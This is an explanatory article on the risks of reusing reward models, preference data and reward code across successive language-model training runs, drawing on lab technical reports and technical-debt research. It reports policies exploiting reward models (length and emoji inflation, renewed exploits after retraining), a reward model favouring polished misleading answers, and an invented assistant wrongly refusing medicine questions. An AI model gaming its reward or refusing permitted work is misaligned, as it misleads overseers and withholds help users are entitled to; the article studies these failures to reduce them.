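# Risks of reusing reward models across successive training runs

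## What reward models are and how they are reused

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model during training. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these scores to teach qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as clarity in an explanation or faithfulness in a summary. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an answer. The reward model gives that answer a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

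Most reward models learn from human judgements about which of two answers is better. Those judgements are expensive to collect, so a laboratory has good reason to reuse them. It can also reuse the reward model itself and the surrounding code in later training runs. A fault in any of these can affect models that nobody had yet planned when the fault arose.

### Training from human feedback

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) set it out in three steps for summarizing Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied much the same steps to OpenAI's GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, and OpenAI carried those methods over to ChatGPT. In both projects, the policy began as a pretrained language model that had already learned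 to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Developers first collect preferences by asking people to read several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. To build the reward model, developers then take a copy of the language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it until the preferred answers tend to score higher. Finally, they optimise the policy against those scores with a reinforcement learning algorithm.

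The cycle can then repeat, with new comparisons of the improved policy's answers. Stiennon and colleagues retrained on all the labels they had gathered so far, so the method reused preference data from early on.

A formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects scores to preferences. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives it in this form:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

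Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $e$ is the constant 2.718. If the first answer scores 1.2 and the second 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers the first. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller preferred the first answer and 1.31 if the labeller preferred the second, so labels to which the model gave a low probability move the scores most.

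Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. A reward model therefore has no natural zero, and both OpenAI teams shifted their scores so that human-written reference answers averaged zero. Raw scores from separately trained reward models are not on a common scale.

The scores are also not especially accurate. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the training groups. Part of the error comes from disagreement among the training labellers, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

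The policy's objective is the reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $x$ is a prompt drawn from the set of training prompts $D$, and $y$ is an answer that the policy generates.
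- $\pi_\phi$ is the policy, $\phi$ stands for its adjustable weights, and $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. Its weights, $\theta$, stay fixed during this step.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the SFT model from which the policy started.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers, $\max_\phi$ means choosing the weights that make this average as large as possible, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

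The average of the logarithmic term over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the reference model's. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to give an answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 that answer loses 0.23 points.

Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Without such a limit, the likely result is overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. But the penalty only limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. If a reward model misjudges ordinary answers, the policy can learn the error without moving far.

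### Rules, programs and AI judges

Learned reward models are now used alongside other scorers. When an answer can be checked, a program can score it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0. For computer code, the program runs a set of tests.

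Such a check takes very little compute, returns the same score every time, and isn't affected by flattery. But it only works when a task has something to check, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly doesn't. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran into a related limit when it trained its model R1-Zero purely on rule-based rewards and found that the model mixed languages in its writing. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added supervised and preference-based training in the later stages.

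Another option is an AI judge, a language model that scores answers using written instructions or a list of criteria called a rubric. Developers often combine several kinds of scorer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model that predicts how a software environment will respond to an agent, adds an AI judge's rubric score to the result of a pass-or-fail program check, weighted nine to one, so failing the check removes at most a tenth of the full reward.

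*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes a reward system with several parts. Rule-based checkers score logic and code, while a model scores tasks without a checkable result by comparing each answer with a fixed reference. For research reports, an AI judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The developers found that the "partially satisfied" verdict often disagreed with experts, so they convert the three verdicts into two reward values.

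A conversion like that is part of the reward code, the program that gathers the material to be scored, calls the scorers and returns a reward. A small choice in this code can change what the policy learns even when every scorer works as intended. Reward models, preference datasets, reward signals and reward code are all reward components, and a team can reuse any of them in its next run.

### Why teams reuse them

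The most obvious reason to reuse a reward model is the cost of human preference data. Lambert puts a single human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a label from an AI model at less than one cent. At those prices, 100,000 human comparisons cost between $100,000 and more than $1 million. Delivery takes weeks, and teams often throw out part of the early batches. Lambert notes that many newcomers avoid collecting human data and instead use AI feedback or reward models that others have already trained.

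Cheap AI labels weaken the financial case for reuse but make reuse riskier. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Random errors partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a reward model can learn a consistent error, and so can every other reward model trained on the same dataset.

Reuse also makes runs comparable. If a team changes its training method and its reward model at the same time, it cannot easily tell which change affected the results. The two models' scores also lack a common zero, so the team cannot compare the runs' reward curves directly. Engineers who have worked with a reward model for a year also have a fair idea of which answers it overrates and how large a penalty it needs. A replacement may be better on average but still fail in ways nobody has seen yet.

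However, a reused reward model may become less accurate as the policy changes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of the method, compared reward models retrained as the policy improved with reward models trained only on answers from the original language model. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the policy from the retrained version 71% of the time. On a task of continuing text in a given style, training only on the original model's answers worked about as well. The loss in quality from keeping old data therefore depends on the task.

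### Six routes for a fault

A fault can pass from one training run to another by six routes. The example for each route involves the same imaginary company, which releases a new version of its assistant every spring and autumn.

The most direct way to reuse a reward model is to load the same checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights, unchanged into the next run. Suppose the company's reward model scores any answer with bullet points half a point too high. The spring assistant learns to answer in bullet points, and the autumn assistant learns to do so again because the reward model still adds the half point. A checkpoint may also be used in a run in less visible ways. Ouyang and colleagues used reward scores to choose their final SFT model, and they used the reward model's weights to initialise the value function, a helper network that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will earn.

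Training a new reward model on the same preference data does not fix a fault in that data. For example, a company's labellers, working to a quota, might pick the longer answer whenever they are unsure. If the company then replaces its reward model with a bigger one trained on the same labels, the new model will also favour longer answers, possibly more reliably than the old one did.

A company can also reuse its reward code. In the invented case, a script cuts every answer off after 2,000 words before it is scored. The company replaces its reward model twice and buys new preference data but keeps the script, so no reward model ever receives the end of a long answer. The closing pages of the assistant's reports get worse with each version.

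Training a model on an earlier model's outputs can pass on a fault even when the new reward is sound. Suppose the spring assistant ends every reply with an apology, and the company selects 50,000 of its best replies as SFT examples for the autumn version. The autumn assistant then learns to apologise by imitating those replies. Reusing outputs in this way is common. According to Lambert, DeepSeek began R1's training with more than 100,000 heavily filtered samples from R1-Zero, and later fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, mostly from a checkpoint of the same run.

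The fifth route is starting the policy from an earlier policy. Suppose the spring assistant wrongly refuses all questions about medicines, and the company saves time by continuing its training instead of going back to the pretrained model. If refusals have little effect on the new reward, nothing removes the habit. The KL penalty can even help preserve it. Lambert points out that the reference model is sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning, in which case the penalty grows as the policy moves away from its old behaviour.

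The last route is a shared base model, the pretrained model from which developers build both policies and reward models. In the invented example, the company's base model gives low probability to regional dialect. The company collects new preferences and writes new reward code but builds the new reward model on the same base, and answers in dialect still score badly.

Experiments support this last route. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, two families of open models. They scored single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher, while those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher. The difference remained when the preference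 data and training procedure were identical, and the team traced it to the word probabilities of the pretrained models, whose influence the new preference data had not removed. The effect was medium-sized, and scores for single words are only indirect evidence of how a finished assistant would behave.

### Versioning, auditing and retirement

Versioning is one of three practices meant to keep reuse under control. It gives each reward component a fixed identifier and records which version went into which training run. The resulting record of what a component came from, and what came from it, is its lineage. The record has to cover data and code as well as the reward checkpoint, because a version number on the checkpoint alone would not identify the imaginary company's truncating script.

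Auditing means examining a component for faults, either before a team reuses it or after something has gone wrong. Developers commonly test a reward model on comparisons held back from its preference dataset. But if the labellers favoured long answers throughout, the held-back comparisons favour them too, and a model that has learned this bias passes the test. An audit therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come from the data or models used to build the component.

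Retiring a component means withdrawing it from use and dealing with the models and data it has already shaped. Deleting a checkpoint only prevents further use. If a faulty reward model had caused the apologies in the invented example, the company could delete that model in an afternoon but would still have to find the 50,000 replies and every later assistant that learned from them.

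## What research on technical debt says about shared components

Software engineers were dealing with faults in shared components long before anyone trained a language model on a reward. They use the term technical debt for the extra work that a shortcut creates later. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. For example, a team that copies a block of code instead of writing a shared function finishes sooner but has to make every later fix twice. The extra work is like interest on a loan, and taking the shortcut can be sensible, just as borrowing can.

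Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their work at Google to apply the metaphor of technical debt to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). In ordinary software, programmers keep components separate so that they can change one without affecting the rest. But a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, so a change in the data can affect other components even if nobody edits the code. The resulting debt lies in the connections between components, where a code review is unlikely to find it. The paper appeared years before language models trained on human preferences, so applying its categories to reward pipelines is an extrapolation.

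### Entanglement and correction cascades

Entanglement means that a team can't change one part of a model in isolation. If the values of one input start to follow a different pattern, retraining the model may shift the weights on all the other inputs too. Sculley and colleagues call this the principle of "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and extend it to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection.

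Changing one part of the objective used to train a policy can alter the effect of another. The effect of β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, depends on how widely the reward scores vary. Suppose a team installs a more accurate reward model, and the typical gap between a good answer and a poor one grows from 1 point to 2. If β stays the same, the penalty counts for half as much relative to the reward, and the policy can drift further.

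*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant, includes a training stage meant to make answers concise, helpful and harmless. When the developers used unfiltered prompts for this stage from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, the model became noticeably worse at other tasks, most visibly coding.

Combining several models can help, but it also entangles them, because combinations often work well when their members' errors cancel out. Suppose a company averages two reward models, one of which scores long answers half a point too high and the other half a point too low. The average is correct, but if the company repairs only the second model, the average becomes a quarter of a point too high.

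A correction cascade starts when a team has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem. The quick option is to train a small second model that adjusts the first model's output. Later the team may add a third model to adjust the second. Each added model is trained to correct the errors of the one before it, so improving the first model can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock". They recommend training the original model to handle the new case, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

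*Rufus-Air* trained its policy against a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and added a penalty proportional to the answer's length. This resembles the first step of a cascade, but it isn't a full one because the penalty is a single layer with a fixed formula. Still, if such a penalty offsets a reward model's bias toward long answers, replacing the reward model with one that lacks this bias will make the answers too short. A team that has stacked up several corrections therefore has a reason to keep a reward model it knows is faulty.

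### Unstable inputs and undeclared consumers

An unstable data dependency is an input that changes over time, often because another team or another model produces it. Even improving such an input can harm the model that uses it. If the input has always been slightly wrong, the model has probably learned to compensate for the error, and it will keep compensating after someone quietly corrects the input.

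An AI judge rented from another company would be an input of this kind. Suppose the judge scores refusals one point too high, and the reward code subtracts a point to compensate. If the judge's owner then fixes the problem in a routine update, the reward code will keep subtracting the point, and every refusal will score one point too low, including the correct ones.

Sculley and colleagues suggest freezing a copy of an unstable input and using it until someone has checked the new version. They warn that frozen copies go stale and that maintaining several versions costs money. Freezing a copy of a reward model means reusing a checkpoint. This protects a run from surprise updates but preserves any fault in the checkpoint. A frozen reward model can also fall behind the policy, as it did in the early experiment on Reddit summaries.

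An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run the model. Often, the model writes its predictions to an accessible log file, and an engineer starts using them in another system. Any later change to the model can then disrupt that system.

Reward scores are tempting to reuse because they give every answer a quality rating. Suppose the imaginary company's training team stores each score beside its answer, and another team uses the scores to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. The training team later finds that the reward model overrates bullet points and withdraws it. The training team warns every team on its list of users, but the other team isn't on the list, so it keeps its bullet-heavy examples.

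There is little evidence on how common undeclared consumers and correction cascades are. *Technical debt in AI-enabled systems* (Recupito, Pecorelli and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 53 practitioners, which used short scenarios to explain each kind of debt. Of the 37 who answered about undeclared consumers, 29 had encountered them rarely or never, yet 30 considered them a severe problem. Of the 36 who answered about correction cascades, 14 had never encountered one. The low reported frequency of undeclared consumers is hard to interpret because a model's owners, by definition, don't know about them. Also, 24 of the 53 respondents worked at companies with fewer than ten employees, which have few other teams that could reuse a model.

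### Feedback loops

In a direct feedback loop, a model influences the data it will later train on. A news recommender, for example, gets reader feedback only on the articles it has shown. Bandit algorithms, which try different options to learn about them, address the problem in theory, but Sculley and colleagues note that they don't necessarily scale to the number of options in a real system. It is more practical to add some randomness to the model's choices or to keep part of the data free from its influence.

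Repeated rounds of RLHF form a direct loop, because each new reward model learns from comparisons of answers that the last one helped to shape. A little algebra shows how a fault can survive this process. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus for bullet points to an otherwise accurate judgement of quality:

$$r(y) = q(y) + b\,z(y)$$

Here $q(y)$ is the quality of answer $y$, $z(y)$ is 1 if the answer has bullet points and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the unwanted bonus, say half a point. Training on preferences uses only the difference between two scores:

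$$r(y_A) - r(y_B) = q(y_A) - q(y_B) + b\,[z(y_A) - z(y_B)]$$

If the policy has learned to put bullet points in every answer, $z$ is 1 for both answers and the last term is zero, so the new comparisons contain no information about $b$. A new reward model that starts from the old one, or that also trains on the old labels, can keep the half point even if the company buys 100,000 new comparisons. Randomness would help here too. If the company asked the policy for plain paragraphs on a random share of prompts, labellers could again compare answers with and without bullet points.

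Hidden feedback loops run through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies that use separate models to predict share prices. A bug in one model changes that company's bids, which affects how the other company's model behaves. Something similar could happen between AI companies if one company's assistant writes text that ends up on the web and a rival pretrains its next base model on that text. The rival's reward model could then inherit a bias towards the first assistant's phrasing. Loops of either kind are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when developers update their models infrequently.

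### Evidence from practice

Sculley and colleagues described these problems from experience and did not count them. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, provide some numbers for faults that begin in data. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 people who were building AI for fields such as health care, farming and credit. Of these, 23 worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers use the term data cascade for a series of events in which a problem with data causes growing harm at later stages. In their count, 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. They found four main causes:

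| Cause | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the physical world | 54.7% | Weather shifted roadside cameras, and a system for detecting traffic violations failed |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | A model predicted poaching sites from records that omitted most poaching attacks |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Data collectors left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
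| Poor documentation | 20.8% | A robotics project lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed its format |

Some cascades took two or three years to appear. One case closely resembles the reuse of preference data. An interviewee who worked on credit assessment trained models on insurers' past claims decisions, and estimated that 10–15% of those decisions were wrong, but nobody could go back and correct them. A team that inherits an old preference dataset may be in much the same position, because it can see which answer the labeller chose but usually can't ask why.

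The 92% figure shows that the problem was familiar to people who handled data for a living, and that many of them discovered it late. It is not an estimate for AI laboratories, because the researchers found some interviewees through personal contacts, the interviewees reported their own experiences, and only five of them worked mainly on language.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on reuse of language models. It reports an April and May 2026 survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and 95 people who build software with such models. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's lineage further back than its immediate parent. Only 22% of publishers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. Lack of time was a more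 common obstacle to documentation than competitive concerns, with 64% saying it often or always got in the way, compared with 13%.

The survey also asked what people do when they suspect a flaw in a parent model. Both groups relied more on testing their own models' behaviour than on tracing dependencies. Testing is quicker, but it only finds faults that somebody thought to test for. About 6% of the people invited took part, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

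Poor records matter more when many models derive from a few base models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 98,436 of 109,211 models, or 90%, to 161 base models. Even a public warning may not stop reuse. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe, for instance because loading the file could run hidden code. They found 3,757 of them named in open-source projects, along with 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones. A name in a project's code doesn't prove that anyone still runs the model, but the recurring patterns of use showed no sign that developers were checking where the models came from.

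### Where the analogy is weak

None of these studies examined reward models, and research on technical debt in AI has mostly focused on problems other than those of shared components. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies. It cites 27 sources on problems with data, but only six on undeclared consumers and four each on entanglement and correction cascades. Research on technical debt involving language models has concentrated on applications. *PromptDebt* (2025), which analysed debt that developers had acknowledged across 93,142 Python files, identified prompt configuration as the main source of debt specific to language models. The research therefore suggests where problems may arise in a reward pipeline, but does not show how often to expect them.

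Faults in ordinary software also differ from faults in reward models because they stop doing damage once engineers remove the faulty code. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. Stopping the code did not bring the money back, but it prevented further losses. Similarly, a spam filter applies its model to each new message, so repairing the model improves its decisions from the next message on.

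A reward model is used during training, and the finished assistant runs without it. If the imaginary company deletes the reward model that overrated bullet points, its assistant's writing will not change, because the preference is now in the policy's weights. Reusing answers for supervised fine-tuning can also pass the preference to later assistants. The security flaws that Nguyen and colleagues studied can be easier to remove. If a file format is unsafe, a developer can save the same weights in a safer one, but changing the format will not remove a learned preference.

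The word "debt" can also mislead, since it suggests that somebody knowingly took a shortcut and can decide when to fix it. A team may take no shortcuts and still pass on a fault because its labellers misunderstood an instruction. Technical debt also mainly takes up engineers' time, whereas much of the harm from a faulty reward falls on users.

A fault in a model's weights need not be permanent. Later training can weaken the faulty behaviour if the new reward penalises it. The company can also go back to a pretrained model that predates the fault and train a new policy with a sound reward, provided it keeps the old assistant's answers out of the training data.

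## What AI labs publish about updating and replacing reward models

AI labs describe their reward models mainly in the technical reports they release with new models or methods. Labs choose what to include in these reports, so they may have practices they don't mention. The reports show that some labs have replaced their reward models as often as every week while keeping most of the preference data used to train them.

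### One reward model for policies of three sizes

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted preferences better, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value function. It would also have needed far more compute. In preliminary tests, the smaller reward models produced equally strong policies. Using the same reward model for every version also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

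The InstructGPT team also used its reward model to set up the baselines it compared InstructGPT with. It used reward scores to pick checkpoints of GPT-3 versions fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, and to choose a prompt that helped the original GPT-3 follow instructions. A fault in this one reward model could therefore have affected the InstructGPT policies of all three sizes and the models they were compared with. Human labellers made the main comparisons, which limited how much such a fault could distort the results.

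Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a lab could repeatedly collect comparisons of answers from its current best policy, train a new reward model on them, and use that model to train a new policy. But most of their own comparisons used answers from supervised policies, and only some used answers from policies trained with a reward model.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly every week for about five weeks. In each round, the researchers trained the best policy they could and asked crowdworkers to compare its answers. They then mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model, instead of continuing to train the previous one.

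They did this because their reward models were least reliable on high-scoring answers, which were rare in the early data. In one test, they split the preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This test can reveal errors that come from one half of the data, but not a bias that all the crowdworkers shared, because that bias would raise both scores.

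The researchers also tested the reward model on comparisons they had written themselves. It chose the better answer 86% of the time, but its most confident mistakes all favoured a polished, misleading answer over an honest but unhelpful one. In the worst case, it strongly preferred a partly wrong explanation of US presidential elections to a reply admitting ignorance.

To test whether fresh comparisons helped, the team trained one policy on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number drawn evenly from three phases of the project. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, and because the datasets were the same size, the gain did not come just from having more data. The researchers acknowledged that the crowdworkers' judgements may also have improved during the project. The newest answers were harder to judge, and the final reward model was right on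 74% of comparisons from the first phase and 67% of those from the last.

The weekly data covered only helpfulness. For harmlessness, the team reused comparisons from the earlier phases, which were known to contain few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request because crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful answers and had picked the more harmful of each pair. Earlier in the project, many policies had learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team kept the old comparisons but reduced this problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to collect better harmlessness data later.

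Meta also collected preferences every week for its Llama 2 chat model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when a policy produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Meta therefore gathered preferences on the latest policies' answers before each round of tuning. It trained five successive policies, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, and held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models.

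Meta's updated reward models still learned from older data. Meta had started with public preference datasets and kept them after collecting 1.4 million comparisons of its own, partly in the hope of making the reward harder to exploit. It saw no sign that the public datasets did any harm. However, Meta trained its safety reward model on all 43,966 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so Anthropic's labelling instructions influenced that model.

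Meta also began reusing old answers. Up to RLHF-V3, it trained each policy only on answers sampled from the previous version, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported considerable improvement, though it gave no figures. An answer that an early reward model scored highly could therefore stay in the training data after Meta replaced that model.

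Labs that buy preference data still commonly receive it in weekly batches. Lambert says a typical contract lasts about six weeks, with the most useful data arriving towards the end. He recommends collecting comparisons of answers from the current family of models, but notes that the need for this is poorly documented.

### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from a more recent Meta project, describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers named each reward model after the date of the last batch of preference data in its training set, so RM_240923 was trained on data up to 23 September 2024. They trained each new reward model on all the earlier batches as well as the latest one.

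The table gives each reward model's accuracy on four batches of annotators' preferences among answers in recorded conversations. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM_240923 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| RM_241018 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| RM_241118 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
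| RM_241229 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing in less than four weeks. Its accuracy on preferences that annotators gave during live chats fell from 60.8% on the September batch to 50.3% on the October batch. The October batch had different conversations as well as answers from newer policies, so changes in the policy may explain only part of the drop. Training on new data did not make later reward models noticeably worse on old batches, which Nie and colleagues credit to keeping their labelling guidelines nearly constant.

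Prompts also went out of date. The team trained two copies of the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the newest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older models. In a test on randomly chosen users, engagement among active users was 10.6% higher with the model trained on the newer prompts.

Regular updates did not prevent overoptimisation. When Nie and colleagues compared version 12 with its predecessor on user conversations, the reward model scored the new version's answers higher 70.7% of the time. For successful versions, the figure was usually between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testing, version 12's figure was 43.7%. After release, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the use of emojis rose sharply around this time.

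The team then set a limit of 65% on the reward model's preference for a new version, with 60% as the ideal. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. One failure and a handful of successes are thin evidence for a threshold. Meta also measured success by engagement, and people may spend more time with a chatbot without being better served by it.

Nie and colleagues also looked for faults in the preference data. They compared the length, formatting and emoji use of preferred and rejected answers, and filtered out some pairs that differed too much in such features. They found that their reward model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts, so they added preference pairs to correct this, along with new examples for training the policy directly. On a difficult test set, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Because the team changed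 both kinds of data, the result doesn't show how much the repaired reward model contributed.

### Correcting a judge during training

Many recent reports describe a generative reward model, a language model trained to reason in writing about an answer before judging it. The Chinese company MiniMax used one for tasks that simple rules could not score. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that this reward model favored longer answers even when a shorter one was better.

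MiniMax first tried to fix this bias before training the policy. It varied the length and quality of the answers in the judge's training data, added examples designed to fool the judge and refined the judge's architecture. It also tested the judge on human-labelled examples. These measures often failed to prevent the bias from affecting the policy. During training, the policy can generate many thousands of answers and learn from those that score well, so it may find weaknesses that a fixed set of examples doesn't cover.

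MiniMax monitored the policy during the run and recalibrated the judge immediately when answers grew longer without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. It also limited the influence of extreme scores. In its account of the method, MiniMax does not say what a recalibration changed, how many took place or how much growth in length triggered one. Recalibration also complicates versioning, because the judge that scores the first answers in a run may differ from the one that scores the last. An accurate record would have to give the step at which each version took over.

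According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the online retailer Shopee took the opposite approach with its model CompassMax-V3, training a judge on a fixed preference dataset and freezing it before reinforcement learning began. Where a reference answer was available, the policy received a reward of 1 if the judge rated its answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise. Freezing the judge simplifies record-keeping, but if engineers discover a bias in it partway through the run, they have to stop the run, correct for the bias elsewhere or accept it.

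Retraining a reward model on its known mistakes may not be enough either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an experiment with a reward model trained on about 30,000 samples. After a policy learned to exploit it, the researchers made about 15,000 new pairs from that run's answers, targeting the exploits they found. They added these pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model and trained a policy against it. The new policy also exploited the retrained reward model, mostly in different ways.

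The researchers retrained the reward model once, in one setting, and were arguing for an alternative. They prefer to detect exploits during training and subtract penalties for them from the reward, which takes fewer resources than retraining. Over time, however, the penalties could accumulate into a correction cascade, in which each penalty depends on the faults of the underlying reward model.

### Reward components shared across NVIDIA's models

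Readers can trace reward components from one model to the next in NVIDIA's reports on Nemotron, its family of open models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to judge pairs of answers by scoring each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranking the two. The training data combined HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's own public preference dataset, with some public votes on chatbot answers and synthetic safety examples. NVIDIA showed the judge each pair in both orders so that it would not learn to favour whichever answer came first, and tracked its accuracy on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and an internal test set.

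When NVIDIA trained Nano against this judge, the responses quickly became longer. Most of the growth was in Nano's reasoning, which the judge did not see. NVIDIA added a length adjustment to its reward code:

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde{w}_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde{w}_i^{\text{answer}}$$

$R_i^{\text{base}}$ is the judge's average score for response $i$. The two $\tilde{w}$ terms measure how short its reasoning and its final answer are compared with the other 15 responses to the same prompt. For each term, the shortest gets 1 and the longest gets 0, and the code then subtracts the group's average.

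The response with the shortest reasoning therefore always gains half a point over the one with the longest, whether the reasoning in a group ranges from 400 to 4,000 words or from 400 to 420. In the second case, 20 words make a difference of half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused much of this system, including Nano's dataset for training from human feedback, its method of building a judge from Qwen3-235B, and its length adjustment. If the half-point gap is too large for some prompts, the same error will have affected the training of both models.

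NVIDIA identifies its judges more clearly than most labs. It released Nano's judge as a separately named model. To train Nemotron 3 Super, it used a later judge on the same Qwen base, *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), whose number matches its release in March 2026. For the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA built and published a judge based on Ultra itself, presumably on an earlier checkpoint, and used it in Ultra's training. Moving from Qwen to Ultra could change the judge's preferences even if the training data stayed the same, given what Christian and colleagues found about reward models built on Llama and Gemma.

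*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the next replacement, a new variant of Ultra's judge trained with a penalty for long reasoning so that scoring would need less compute. NVIDIA added newly collected preference data to a training blend otherwise similar to Ultra's. It also changed the reward code so that the judge compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4, instead of with the policy's other answers. NVIDIA also replaced the overall score with an average over separate criteria.

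NVIDIA released its March 2026 judge under a licence that allows commercial use. Publishing the judge lets outsiders look for faults that NVIDIA missed, but it also makes the judge harder to retire, because NVIDIA can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

### A policy that judges itself

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used V3 itself to judge V3's answers to open-ended questions, rather than building a separate judge from it. On RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, V3 scored 87.0% on average, about the same as the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in the comparison (86.7%). Taking a majority vote over six judgements raised V3's score to 89.6%.

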